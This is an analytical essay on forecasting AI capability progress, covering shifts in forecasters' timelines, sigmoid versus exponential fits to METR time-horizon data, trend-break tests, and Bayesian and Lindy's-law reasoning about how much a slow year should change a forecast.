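| Period | Direction of timelines | Gain in the best Epoch score | Same gain as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | Short, after the first reasoning models | 4.8 points | about 10 |
| July–December 2025 | Lengthening | 7.6 points | about 15 |
| January–February 2026 | Shortening | 1.2 points | about 7 |

The index rose faster in the half-year when forecasters' timelines lengthened than in the half-year before. It rose more slowly in the two months when timelines shortened again, but that last row of the table depends heavily on the end date. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 158.6, on 5 March, and extending the period by five days to include it raises the rate to about 20 points a year. The table rules out that forecasters were following the index, but it can't prove that they moved in the wrong direction,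 because rates over such short periods mostly reflect release dates.

METR's time-horizon measure doesn't explain why forecasters lengthened their timelines either. On METR's older tasks, the best horizon rose from 91 minutes in April 2025 to 289 minutes in November. The measure fits the later shortening of timelines better, since Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours in February 2026.

Wiblin argues that people expected less future progress because of what they had learned about its causes. They had hoped that training on mathematics and code would also make models good at messier work, such as organising an event, but during 2025 it became clear that this mostly wasn't happening. Analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that more than two-thirds of the gain from reasoning models came from longer thinking time. Going from almost no thinking time to a minute was feasible, but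 the world doesn't have enough chips to multiply it by another hundred for everyday use.

Ord also estimated that models might learn a millionth as much per unit of compute from reinforcement learning as they had from pre-training. In reinforcement learning, a model may write hundreds of pages while attempting a problem and then learn only whether its final answer was right.

This is a reasonable reason to lengthen a forecast after a year of fast progress. If much of the year's gain was a one-off, it should raise expectations for the next year less than a repeatable gain would. But some of the evidence was weaker than it seemed. In a February 2026 update, 80,000 Hours acknowledged that the one-in-a-million figure relied on limited data about early reasoning models. It also reported Epoch AI's reply to Ord that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year.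 On one hard reasoning test, OpenAI had cut the cost of the same performance from $4,500 a question to $11 in about a year.

Several researchers also objected that a comparison of training efficiency doesn't capture how reinforcement learning let models complete longer software tasks. Older models, they said, almost always failed at tasks longer than about ten minutes, however much thinking time they had.

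Wiblin himself said he was unsure of the pessimistic argument. Developers had already got large gains from pre-training, then from training on human feedback, then from reasoning, and each time they found something new to scale as gains from the old method shrank. A similar succession of methods kept some older technologies on trend. Such a succession can stop, but no one could tell from Ord's arguments about the current method whether this one was about to end.

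The index so far supports the optimists. Its best score rose from 155.1 in December 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, or about 15 points a year. Six months isn't long enough to dismiss the argument, since a method can stop producing gains later than its critics expect.

The AI Futures Project lengthened its forecasts by one to two years because its first model had not accounted for improvements getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Correcting that omission would have lengthened the forecast even in a year of fast progress, so the revision shouldn't count as a response to slow progress.

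By February 2026, people were shortening their forecasts again. Anthropic and OpenAI had released strong coding models on the same day, and Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code had become popular over the winter holidays. 80,000 Hours suspected that people had overreacted in both directions. AI may have become useful enough for many more people to adopt it, which would feel like acceleration even if the underlying progress was steady.

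Other forecasters treated the recent speedup as temporary from the start. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post from early 2026, argued that the doubling time would probably return to seven months during 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute. Two years of doubling every three and a half months would still leave time horizons about ten times longer than the old trend predicted, or two years ahead of it. On that view, a slower 2026 would have been almost no setback relative to the original trendline, but a serious disappointment to a forecaster who had switched to the faster one.

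### How the forecasts scored

Wiblin describes a study of predictions about AI that relatively bullish forecasters made at the start of 2025. They overestimated some capability test results and underestimated others, but on average they were about right. They greatly underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which they expected to reach $16 billion and which reached about $30 billion.

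That result makes it harder to justify the mood of late 2025 as a reaction to missed expectations. Test scores had roughly matched optimists' predictions, and customers had paid nearly twice as much as predicted. Experts more broadly seem to have been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts, concluded that they were underestimating progress on benchmarks.

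*AI 2027* erred the other way. The AI Futures Project graded actual progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later at about 75%. At 65%, two years of the story would take a little over three years, and at 75%, two years and eight months. But it would be unfair to score the scenario as its authors' central forecast. Wiblin notes that when they published it, they expected a superhuman coder about a year and a half later than in the story.

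A grade of 65% doesn't necessarily mean the year was slow. The scenario assumed very rapid progress, so the real pace could fall well short of it and still match or exceed the historical trend.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, changed her mind much faster. In January 2026, she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and she went higher in case the recent speed-up was real. Within weeks, METR published its 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the year-end time horizon would be over 100 hours.

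Her January median implied that the horizon would double roughly every six months, slightly faster than the long-run trend. To reach 100 hours from Opus 4.6's horizon, it would have to double every three and a half months. Her forecast had in effect moved from near the long-run trend to near the recent one after a single, very uncertain estimate.

Cotra relied on more than the 12-hour figure. Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours, and it solved four of them reliably. AI agents had also completed some precisely specified projects that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a C compiler. These results are good reasons to raise the forecast, but weaker reasons for a median more than twice the top of her earlier range, especially as she admitted that METR's tasks could hardly distinguish between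 models at that level.

She also returned to a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. Other forecasters had told her in January that 10% seemed a bit high, but after Opus 4.6 she thought it was about right again. The same evidence led her to quadruple her time-horizon forecast, but she did not raise this probability above 10% because she still thought models lacked the judgment and creativity that research needs.

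In May, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. This didn't settle whether January's forecast was too low, because the estimate is consistent with a time horizon of either 24 or 100 hours by December.

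## Can a plateau be recognised while it is beginning?

Forecasters who suspect a plateau usually either fit an S-curve and calculate when growth will level off, or test whether the growth rate has changed, without assuming a ceiling. Both methods work much better on a finished record than on one whose last few years are still in doubt.

### Why early data can't fix the ceiling

Take a quantity that doubles every year from a starting value of 1. Compare it with two logistic curves that begin almost identically but level off at 10,000 and at 1,000:

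| Year | Exponential | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 16.0 | 15.7 |
| 6 | 64 | 63.6 | 60.2 |
| 8 | 256 | 250 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 2,906 | 804 |

After six years, the lowest curve is 6% below the exponential. At its inflection point, around year 10, it is at half the exponential's value. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from about half its central estimate to more than twice it, so one measurement that noisy couldn't reveal the gap even then. A forecaster has more than one measurement, but must also estimate the growth rate from them, and a slightly lower estimate would hide part of the gap.

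Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why this happens with any S-curve. They write growth as

*dy/dt = k · H(y) · y*

Here k is the initial growth rate and H is a damping term that starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling. For a logistic curve with ceiling L, H is 1 − y/L. Early data come from when H is close to 1, so they contain a lot of information about k and very little about L. After the inflection point, the reverse is true.

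In some families of curves, the early data contain no information about the ceiling. For example, if H stays at exactly 1 until y reaches half the ceiling and then falls in a straight line, growth is purely exponential up to the halfway point. Even unlimited, perfectly accurate data from before that point couldn't show whether the ceiling is low or high. Three exact values completely determine a logistic curve, including its ceiling, but only because the logistic assumes that damping increases in direct proportion to y from the start. If a forecaster picks the logistic for convenience, the estimated ceiling depends mostly on that assumption.

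Sandberg and colleagues found that premature fits also tend to err in one direction, placing the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. They recommend treating such a ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think damping is strong early and then eases.

Forecasters have repeatedly predicted peak oil too early. In 1956, the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have predicted an imminent peak ever since, but production has kept rising. These forecasters had decades of data and a good reason to expect a limit, since oil is finite. Epidemiologists had similar trouble with COVID-19. A paper published in July 2020 predicted that infections would peak that October and total 14.12 million worldwide. By September 2021, the count was at least ten times as high.

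Knowing how a process works can help. In one simulation, Sandberg and colleagues drew five noisy points from before the inflection of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. The test was forgiving because the method considered only ceilings between 0 and 2, a range centred on the true value, and nobody can put bounds like that on a time horizon.

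They also simulated two epidemics in which a small group catches the disease quickly and the other 90% of the population catches it later, if at all. The two case counts were the same for 18 days and then diverged sharply, because the early cases contained no information about how susceptible the majority was. Similarly, if the early gains in AI came mostly from work that is easy to check, they may not reveal much about where progress on other work will level off.

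### A sigmoid fitted to METR's data

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued that METR's data fit a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They used METR's estimates for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. METR had reported that a sigmoid fitted to its data had an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues' sigmoid had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper came out.

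Their curve is

*h = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂)*

where h is the time horizon, d the model's release date, σ the logistic function and γ the ceiling. At the inflection point, h is half of γ. On METR's older tasks, o3 had a horizon of 91 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 one of 110 minutes in July. That suggests a value of about 103 minutes in early June and a ceiling of roughly 205 minutes, or a little under three and a half hours.

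Ge and colleagues also offer a reason to expect a plateau. In their second model, a system's horizon is the product of its base ability, which comes from pre-training and similar methods, and a boost from reasoning:

*h = γ₁ · base(d) · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning(d))*

The "base" and "reasoning" terms are both sigmoids, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, base ability was levelling off just as reasoning training arrived, which kept overall growth looking exponential.

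One theorem covers a simplified model in which progress is the product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points. At first, every component grows exponentially, so their growth rates add up. Each component stops contributing soon after its inflection point, and overall growth slows by a step each time. After the last inflection point, progress plateaus unless someone invents a new component.

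The theorem is correct, but it can't show that AI progress has this form. In the simplified version, the growth rate can only fall, whereas METR's estimates show that it rose after 2024. The fitted version allows a rise because the reasoning term switches on partway through. But at most seven of the 15 models were trained for reasoning, and the last came out more than six months before the supposed inflection point for reasoning. That date therefore depends heavily on the assumption that reasoning follows a sigmoid, which is the problem Sandberg and colleagues describe.

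Ge and colleagues make only modest claims for their dates. They say they want to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Position* (2026), has the same aim and also calls for better ways of evaluating AI forecasts, but its full title now includes the claim that AI capabilities "Are Not Increasing Exponentially". Their argument supports the modest aim much better than it supports that claim.

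### Minutes or their logarithm?

METR fits its trendline to the logarithm of the horizon, whereas Ge and colleagues fitted their single sigmoid by minimising squared errors in minutes. This choice strongly affects the result.

The reported mean squared error is 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential, or typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. Five minutes is 3% of GPT-5.1 Codex Max's time horizon but more than a hundred times GPT-2's. Matching the early models therefore does almost nothing to improve a fit measured in minutes.

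The table below uses METR's horizons as Epoch AI lists them. The sigmoid column uses the 6 June inflection point, a ceiling of 205 minutes and the growth rate that best suits them. Its mean squared error is about 26, so it should be close to the published curve. The last column is an exponential fitted to the same 15 horizons, also by squared error in minutes:

| Model | METR's estimate | Sigmoid | Exponential |
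|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 seconds | 0.0001 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 5.4 minutes | 0.3 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| o1-preview | 22 minutes | 22 minutes | 31 minutes |
| o3 | 91 minutes | 82 minutes | 74 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 127 minutes | 116 minutes |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 162 minutes | 162 minutes | 176 minutes |
| Typical miss, all 15 models | – | 5 minutes | 9 minutes |

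The sigmoid fits the models from late 2024 onwards very well, but it is about 17 times too low for GPT-4 and more than 10,000 times too low for GPT-2. Refitting the exponential in minutes reduces its mean squared error from 340 to about 85, so most of the sigmoid's apparent advantage came from fitting it in minutes and the exponential in logarithms.

The comparison by Ge and colleagues shows another sign of the same problem. One version of their two-part model uses exponentials in place of sigmoids. It should fit at least as well as METR's curve, because it could reproduce that curve almost exactly by setting the contribution from reasoning close to zero. Its reported error is instead more than eight times larger, because they fitted their two-part models to METR's individual task results and then scored them in minutes. They acknowledge that these differences make the comparison unfair,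 and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it.

Even on their own measure, the data only loosely constrain the ceiling. A sigmoid with a ceiling of 400 minutes typically misses by about 7 minutes, compared with 5 for theirs, and its inflection point moves to January 2026. METR's interval for GPT-5 alone runs from 67 to 271 minutes, so a 2-minute difference is too small to decide between the two ceilings.

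A logarithmic scale is better for this series. METR's uncertainty is roughly proportional to the horizon, so an error of a factor of two should count about equally for GPT-4 and GPT-5. A fit in minutes stays close to the newest models, which matter most for a short forecast, but a forecaster can get the same advantage by starting the trendline later, without treating most of the record as negligible.

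Later models went well above the curve. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the dataset, and METR estimated its horizon at 289 minutes on the same tasks, about 40% above the 205-minute ceiling. The estimate's interval began at 109 minutes, so it alone couldn't rule out the sigmoid. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours in February 2026, four times the 3 hours the curve gives for its release date. METR had switched to new tasks by then, but its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the new estimates generally fell within the old intervals, so the switch probably doesn't explain a fourfold gap.

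Astral Codex Ten gives the paper first place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame" because the next model scored so far above the paper's curve. The criticism is fair, though the long-run exponential did little better here. A line that starts at GPT-4 and doubles every 196 days gives less than 4 hours for the day Opus 4.6 came out. The two-part model is harder to assess because its projection stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, and by then the best models had reached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

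A forecaster who can't tell from the data when a trend will end still needs a default estimate. Astral Codex Ten proposes using Lindy's law, under which a process nobody understands will on average continue for about as long as it has already lasted. In the simplest version, a trend that is T years old has a probability of s/(T + s) of ending within the next s years. A trend that began in 2019 and is seven years old has a 2/9 chance, or 22%, of ending within two years.

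This default also depends on the start date. If the relevant trend is the faster one that began in 2024, it was about two years old in 2026, and the same formula gives a 50% chance. Lindy's law still shows that a claim of a plateau this particular year needs some specific evidence. Sandberg and colleagues think a similar rule can help estimate the inflection date of a process whose start is known, but they urge caution.

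### Testing for a change of slope

A forecaster can look for a trend break without deciding where growth will stop. The simplest method fits a line with one bend:

*y(t) = a + bt + c · max(0, t − τ)*

The slope is b before the break date τ and b + c afterwards. A negative c means a slowdown, and a c close to −b means a plateau. The computer tries many values of τ and keeps the one that gives the smallest sum of squared errors.

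A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it has two extra parameters, c and τ. Statisticians therefore add a penalty for each parameter to a measure of misfit and prefer the curve with the lower total. The penalty per parameter is 2 in the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the logarithm of the number of observations in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC).

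Epoch AI used this method to date the acceleration of its capabilities index to April 2024. Across 17 record-setting models released between December 2021 and December 2025, the best-fitting slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 index points a year. Adding the bend improved the fit by 9.2 points before any penalty. The penalty for its two extra parameters is 4 points under AIC and 5.7 under BIC, so the model with the bend still scored better by about 5 points under AIC and 3.5 under BIC. Epoch AI converts these margins to an evidence ratio of 13.5 and a Bayes factor of 5.7 in favour of the bend.

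That is moderately strong evidence of a change, but the size of the change is much less certain. Epoch AI's 90% intervals are 6 to 11 points a year before the break and 13 to 18 after it. The new rate could have been 1.3 to 3.1 times the old one. Epoch AI compared the bent line only with a straight one, so its test can't distinguish a sudden break from a gradual acceleration.

The penalties may also be too lenient. Epoch AI searched 5,000 possible dates, and a search that wide can often find a convincing bend in random noise. Ho and colleagues tested their own, similar method on simulated AI progress with no acceleration. It falsely reported that the slope had at least doubled in 38% of cases on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record.

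When Ho and colleagues simulated a real doubling of the slope, the method usually detected it within two or three months if the noise was moderate. Detecting it that quickly means accepting frequent false alarms. With a 38% false-alarm rate, an alarm multiplies the odds of a real acceleration by at most 2.6, so an initial probability of 20% should rise to no more than about 40%. The researchers recommend using the method to flag periods for closer study. On the real data, the method also found a break in April 2024, but the slope had risen by a factor of 1.95, just short of the doubling they had set as the threshold.

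Dating a break in a trend is harder than detecting one. Epoch AI puts the acceleration in METR's time horizons at October 2024, shortly after the first reasoning model. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a forum discussion, cites a fit with the break in February or March, before any reasoning model existed, and notes that several models without built-in reasoning already lie on the faster trendline. If the earlier date is right, reasoning models can't have started the acceleration, though they may have sustained it. The data are too sparse to settle the matter.

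### Eight curves and a test on later data

Penalties are an indirect guard against overfitting. Predicting data that the curve hasn't seen is a more direct one, and Epoch AI relied on it in the April 2026 study that favoured separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Its eight curves were:

| Curve | What happens to yearly gains |
|---|---|
| Straight line | They stay constant |
| Reasoning split | Reasoning and non-reasoning models each have their own level and constant gain |
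| Line with at most one bend | They change once, if BIC favours a change |
| Log-augmented line | They increase, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | They increase by the same amount every year |
| Power law | They increase in proportion to a power of time |
| Exponential | They increase by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbola | They become infinite at a finite date |

Epoch AI fitted these curves to four measures: its own capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, a measure it built by combining several mathematics benchmarks, and another it built from WeirdML results.

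The researchers validated the curves using an expanding window. They fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff date, measured its error in predicting later models, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The first cutoff was January 2024 for METR's data, June 2024 for the Epoch index, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. They chose in advance to judge the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead.

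They also prepared the data in four ways, in case the choice of models determined the result. One version used only record-setting models, and another used each company's main numbered releases. The other two used the best score to date on each day, either held flat between records or rising smoothly between them. The smooth version matters because frequent releases can look like faster progress. The broad conclusions were the same in all four.

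Separate trends for reasoning models and other models fit the data best on every measure except WeirdML, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as others. But several accelerating curves fit almost as well on those three measures, so Epoch AI says it can't give a precise growth rate. To decide which fits were close, the researchers removed single observations, or blocks of a tenth of the data, and checked whether the ranking changed. They describe this as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

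Epoch AI suggests that progress on WeirdML may have failed to accelerate because developers hadn't focused their training on its restrictive format. It also warns that the acceleration may not extend to work that computers can't easily check.

The validation is clearly better than judging a curve by the data used to fit it, but it can't remove hindsight from the choice of candidate curves. Epoch AI knew in 2026 that reasoning models had been important, but a forecaster in early 2024 would have had no reason to propose that split. The repeated tests also share most of their data, so doing best in many of them is weaker evidence for a curve than doing best in the same number of independent tests.

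None of the eight curves is an S-curve. The line with a bend could turn downward, and the reasoning split could have a slower second line, but the others can only hold steady or speed up. The study is therefore good evidence against a slowdown up to early 2026, but it gives little evidence of how soon a future slowdown would become visible.

### How long would a slowdown take to show?

A hypothetical example illustrates the delay in recognising a slowdown. Suppose a capability index gains an average of 15 points a year, with a standard deviation of 6 points, and each year's deviation from the average is independent of the others. The underlying rate then halves to 7.5 points a year.

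The forecaster compares the average gain since the change with the average gain before it. With n years of earlier data and m years of later data, the standard error of the difference is

*6 × √(1/n + 1/m)*

A common threshold for a clear result is a difference of two standard errors. The expected difference here is 7.5 points, so the standard error has to fall to 3.75:

| Years of earlier data | Years until a halving reaches two standard errors | Years until a complete stop does |
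|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17.5 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 5.2 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 0.7 |

With only three years of earlier data, the forecaster doesn't know the old rate well enough to be sure that the new one is lower, and each further year of waiting adds little certainty. If the earlier record covered less than about two and a half years, the difference would never reach the threshold. A longer record shortens the wait a lot at first, but even a forecaster who knew the old rate exactly would have to wait more than two and a half years.

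After one year at the halved rate, a forecaster with a ten-year record would expect a difference of only 1.2 standard errors. If the rate had not changed, a gain of 7.5 points or less would still occur by chance in about one year out of nine.

These waiting times are optimistic because they assume that the observed difference exactly matches the expected one. About half of forecasters would miss the halving at that point by chance. For an 80% chance of crossing the threshold, the forecaster with ten years of data would have to wait nearly 11 years. Persistent shocks also lengthen the wait. If shocks carried over from one year to the next as strongly as in Farmer and Lafond's best fit for technology costs, the 3.4-year wait would become about eight years, and a three-year record would never be enough.

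A complete stop is much easier to detect than a partial slowdown. The expected difference is twice as large, and it reaches two standard errors in less than a year even with the shortest record in the table. Reaching an 80% chance of detection takes about a year and a half with ten years of data, and a little over two years with three years of data. A forecaster could therefore recognise a sudden plateau fairly soon, if the measure still worked. A gradual plateau would first look like a partial slowdown, which takes years to detect.

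Less noise makes the wait much shorter. If the standard deviation were 3 points instead of 6, the forecaster with ten years of data could expect to detect a halving in about eight months. The simulations by Ho and colleagues found changes so quickly partly because combining many models and benchmarks reduced the noise, and partly because they allowed for false alarms. But a wider range of models can't reduce the luck that affects the whole field at once, such as a delayed generation of chips.

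The acceleration of 2024 took a while to establish. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, METR's original report in March 2025 said that horizons might have started doubling every three to five months, but it had only six data points. METR's larger update, which supported the idea, came ten months later. The data behind Epoch AI's April 2024 break run to December 2025, 20 months after the break. That change, 7 points a year, was about as large as the halving in the example. Most decisions that depend on a forecast can't wait that long, so forecasters usually have to choose how much to revise their forecasts before any test can confirm a break.

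## How much should one slow year change a forecast?

If nobody knows why a year was slow, a forecaster should usually lower the forecast by somewhat more than that year's shortfall from the trend. The forecaster should also raise the estimated probability of a plateau, but usually keep it below one half. In an invented example, a series gains an average of 1.0 a year for ten years and reaches 10.0, so its trendline passes through 16.0 in year 16. In year 11, the series gains only 0.2.

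### Three forecasts from the same record

The forecast for year 16 depends on what happens to the missing 0.8.

Under a random walk with drift, growth resumes after the slow year, but the shortfall is permanent. The series continues from 10.2, and its estimated slope is the total gain divided by the number of years, 10.2/11, or 0.93. Five more years at that rate bring it to 14.8. The forecast has fallen by 1.2, of which 0.8 is the shortfall and less than 0.4 comes from the lower slope.

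If shocks fade, the series returns to its old line and the forecast changes little. A regression through all the points gives a forecast of 15.6, assuming the earlier points lay exactly on the old line. If the slow rate is permanent, the series reaches only 11.2.

| Assumption | Slope | Level in year 16 | Reaches 16.0 in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old trendline, ignoring year 11 | 1.00 | 16.0 | year 16 |
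| Series returns to its line | 0.97 | 15.6 | year 16.4 |
| Ground lost, growth resumes | 0.93 | 14.8 | year 17.3 |
| Slow rate is permanent | 0.20 | 11.2 | year 40 |

The random-walk result has a simple general form. If the latest of m yearly gains falls short of the earlier average by s, the forecast for τ years ahead drops by

*s(1 + τ/m)*

The five-year forecast would drop by 1.0 instead of 1.2 if 20 good years came before the slow one, and by 2.1 if only two did. Someone who extends the slow rate, as in the permanent slowdown in the last row, is fitting a trendline to the slow year alone. This is the same as setting m to 1, and it gives a drop of 4.8.

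Whether a technology recovers the progress it lost in a slowdown depends on the cause. Solar prices fell below their old trendline once the silicon shortage ended, and METR's time horizons caught up about two years after GPT-4, but hard-disk density never made up for its first slowdown. When the cause is unknown, it is better to assume the loss is permanent, because Farmer and Lafond found that random walks, which treat shocks as permanent, forecast technology costs better than regressions did.

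Farmer and Lafond's data also give a reason to go slightly lower. Bad years tended to follow bad years. If this carry-over is as strong as the value that best matched their forecast errors, the gain in year 12 would be only about half the usual one, which would lower the forecast for year 16 by almost another 0.5. The weaker carry-over they measured directly would lower it by about 0.2. They leave this adjustment out of their central forecasts for simplicity.

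Assuming a permanent loss instead of a recovery changes the forecast by 0.8, while assuming a permanent slowdown instead of a permanent loss changes it by 3.6. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the probability of a plateau.

### Putting a probability on the plateau

To update that probability with Bayes' rule, the forecaster multiplies the odds they gave a plateau before the slow year by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more likely such a year is under a plateau than under the old trend.

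Suppose the forecaster started with a 10% chance that growth would drop to 0.2 a year from year 11, or odds of 1 to 9. If a slow year is four times as likely under that plateau as under the old trend, the odds become 4 to 9, or 31%. A second slow year would make them 16 to 9, or 64%. If year 12 were normal instead, and a normal year counted equally strongly against a plateau, the probability would return to 10%.

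Averaging the plateau and random-walk forecasts with these weights gives 13.7 for year 16. This average describes the forecaster's beliefs poorly because it lies between two clusters of outcomes. The problem is worse for dates. With yearly shocks of about half the average gain, the median date for reaching 16.0 moves from about year 16 to about year 18. The average date moves from about year 18 to year 24, because it includes a 31% chance of waiting until year 40. Two people with identical beliefs could therefore report different delays, two years if they use the median or six if they use the average.

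The starting probability and the likelihood ratio both matter a lot:

| Chance of a plateau beforehand | After a slow year, ratio 1.5 | Ratio 4 | Ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 17% | 34% |
| 10% | 14% | 31% | 53% |
| 20% | 27% | 50% | 71% |

The likelihood ratio is easier to pin down, because it depends mostly on how noisy the series is. Suppose yearly gains follow a normal distribution with standard deviation K, and their average is 1.0 under the old trend and 0.2 on a plateau. The likelihood ratio for a gain of 0.2 is then

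*e^(0.32/K²)*

The table below applies this to five of Farmer and Lafond's technologies. It treats each one's average yearly improvement as 1.0 and starts from a 10% chance of a plateau:

| Technology | Yearly shock as a share of the average gain | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a plateau after a slow year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.48 | 4.0 | 31% |
| Hard disks | 0.55 | 2.9 | 24% |
| PVC plastic | 0.86 | 1.5 | 15% |
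| DNA sequencing | 0.99 | 1.4 | 13% |
| Solar modules | 1.50 | 1.2 | 11% |

A ratio of 4 therefore suits a technology that improved as steadily as transistors did. For solar modules, a year with a fifth of the usual progress would have been almost no evidence of a plateau. Even these ratios are upper limits on the evidence for a plateau, because they assume that its growth rate exactly matches the gain the forecaster observed, and any other rate would fit that year less well.

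AI's short record makes its yearly shocks harder to estimate. Across the technologies they studied, Farmer and Lafond found that the typical shock was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the average yearly gain, measured in natural logarithms. If that relationship held for a time horizon that doubles every seven months, its typical shock would be 0.78 times its average gain. The ratio would then be 1.7, which would raise a 10% chance of a plateau to 16%. This is only a rough guide, because it extrapolates beyond the fastest technology they studied. An index with shocks of 0.4 times its average gain, as in the earlier example of how long a slowdown takes to detect, would give a ratio of 7.4 and raise the same 10% chance to 45%.

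With transistor-like noise, a gain of 0.2 is 4 times as likely on the plateau as under the old trend. Using the chance of a gain of 0.2 or less overstates this ratio. That chance is about 5% under the old trend and 50% on the plateau, which gives a ratio of more than 10 and a probability of a plateau of about 54%. But it includes gains of zero or below, which would have been stronger evidence and didn't happen.

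The rise to 64% after a second slow year assumes that the two years are independent. If shocks carry over, one slow year makes another more likely even when the trend is intact. With the carry-over that best fitted Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors, two slow years together have a likelihood ratio of 6.8 instead of 16, and the probability reaches 43%. The weaker carry-over gives 51%. In both cases, two slow years in a row are still serious evidence against the trend.

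### Lindy's law as a starting point

The 10% starting probability was an assumption. A forecaster who doesn't understand what drives a trend could instead use Lindy's law to estimate that probability from the trend's age. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, proposes this law as a default.

Alexander explains the intuition with geysers. If a visitor who knows nothing else about geysers reads a sign saying that one last erupted ten minutes ago, another eruption within the hour seems quite likely. If the sign said it last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption within the hour would be astonishing, because the visitor would have arrived at the very end of a long wait.

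Alexander gives a 22% chance that the trend since 2019 ends within two years. That figure follows if the present is equally likely to fall at any point in the trend's life. The trend is seven years old, so if it ends within two years, more than 7/9 of its life has already passed. The chance of that is 1 − 7/9, or about 22%.

The invented series is ten years old, so the same rule gives it a 1/11 chance of ending within one year. This is about 9%, close to the assumed 10%.

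Laplace reached a similar result by a different route in the early 19th century (Ord, 2023, *The Lindy Effect*). He imagined drawing balls from an urn with an unknown mix of black and white, putting each one back before drawing the next. If every mix is equally likely at the start and the first n balls are all white, the chance that the next is black is 1/(n + 2). If each good year counts as a white ball, then after ten good years in a row the chance that the next is not good is 1/12, or about 8%.

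In Laplace's example, the urn never changes, but a long run of white balls makes it less likely that the urn holds many black ones. Likewise, a trend's survival can be good evidence that its yearly risk of ending is low, even if the trend isn't getting any sturdier. Ord shows that this still holds if the risk grows as a power of time, but not if it grows exponentially, as it does for people in later life. That exception might apply to AI. If the chance of hitting a limit rises with training compute, and compute grows fivefold a year, seven years of survival are much weaker evidence that the trend will continue.

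Lindy's law also has more than one version. It can mean that the *median* remaining life equals the age so far, or that the *mean* does, and Ord shows that these can't always both be true. Alexander describes the law in terms of an average, but the 22% comes from the median version. In that version the mean remaining life is infinite, because a small chance of an extremely long life dominates it. In a third version, a trend's health drifts up and down at random until it falls below a fatal level, and the median remaining life is three times the age.

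The table gives the chance of ending within two years under each version, and for two choices of start date:

| Version | Counting from 2019 (7 years) | Counting from 2024 (2 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Median remaining life is three times the age | 12% | 29% |
| Median remaining life equals the age | 22% | 50% |
| Mean remaining life equals the age | 40% | 75% |

The start date matters at least as much as the version. Alexander says the clock should start when the trend last changed shape, and the acceleration that Epoch AI found makes 2024 hard to dismiss as that date. But the seven-year count is also defensible if "the trend" means rapid improvement, even if its pace changes. *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect*, a forum post on whether anyone can test the rule, also lists the difficulty of defining the thing whose age counts.

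A rule that estimates when a trend will change doesn't predict whether it will speed up or slow down, and in 2024 it sped up. On the longer count, the chance of a plateau within two years must therefore be lower than 22%, unless every change is a plateau.

The rule also gives a one-year-old slowdown a 2/3 chance of ending within the next two years. This calculation and the one for the original trend are equally reliable. Anyone who treats a slow year as the start of a new trend should therefore expect the new pace to be short-lived.

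### When the age of a trend is a poor guide

The formula behind the 22% is usually associated with the physicist J. Richard Gott, who published it in 1993. Gott's 95% range for how much longer something will last runs from 1/39 of its age to 39 times its age. For a seven-year-old trend, that is about two months to 273 years.

Ranges this wide are often right. Gott tested them on the 44 New York plays running on the day the paper appeared. Ord reports that 42 had closed by 2016, all within their ranges. Of 313 world leaders then in power, 94% left office within theirs.

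Those results support the rule less than they seem to. If people estimated every year of their lives that they would live as many more years as they already had, half of the estimates would be too high and half too low. But a baby's estimates would be far too short and a 90-year-old's far too long. Ord argues that the rule can be calibrated over a whole population and still be very inaccurate for a particular member whose age is known.

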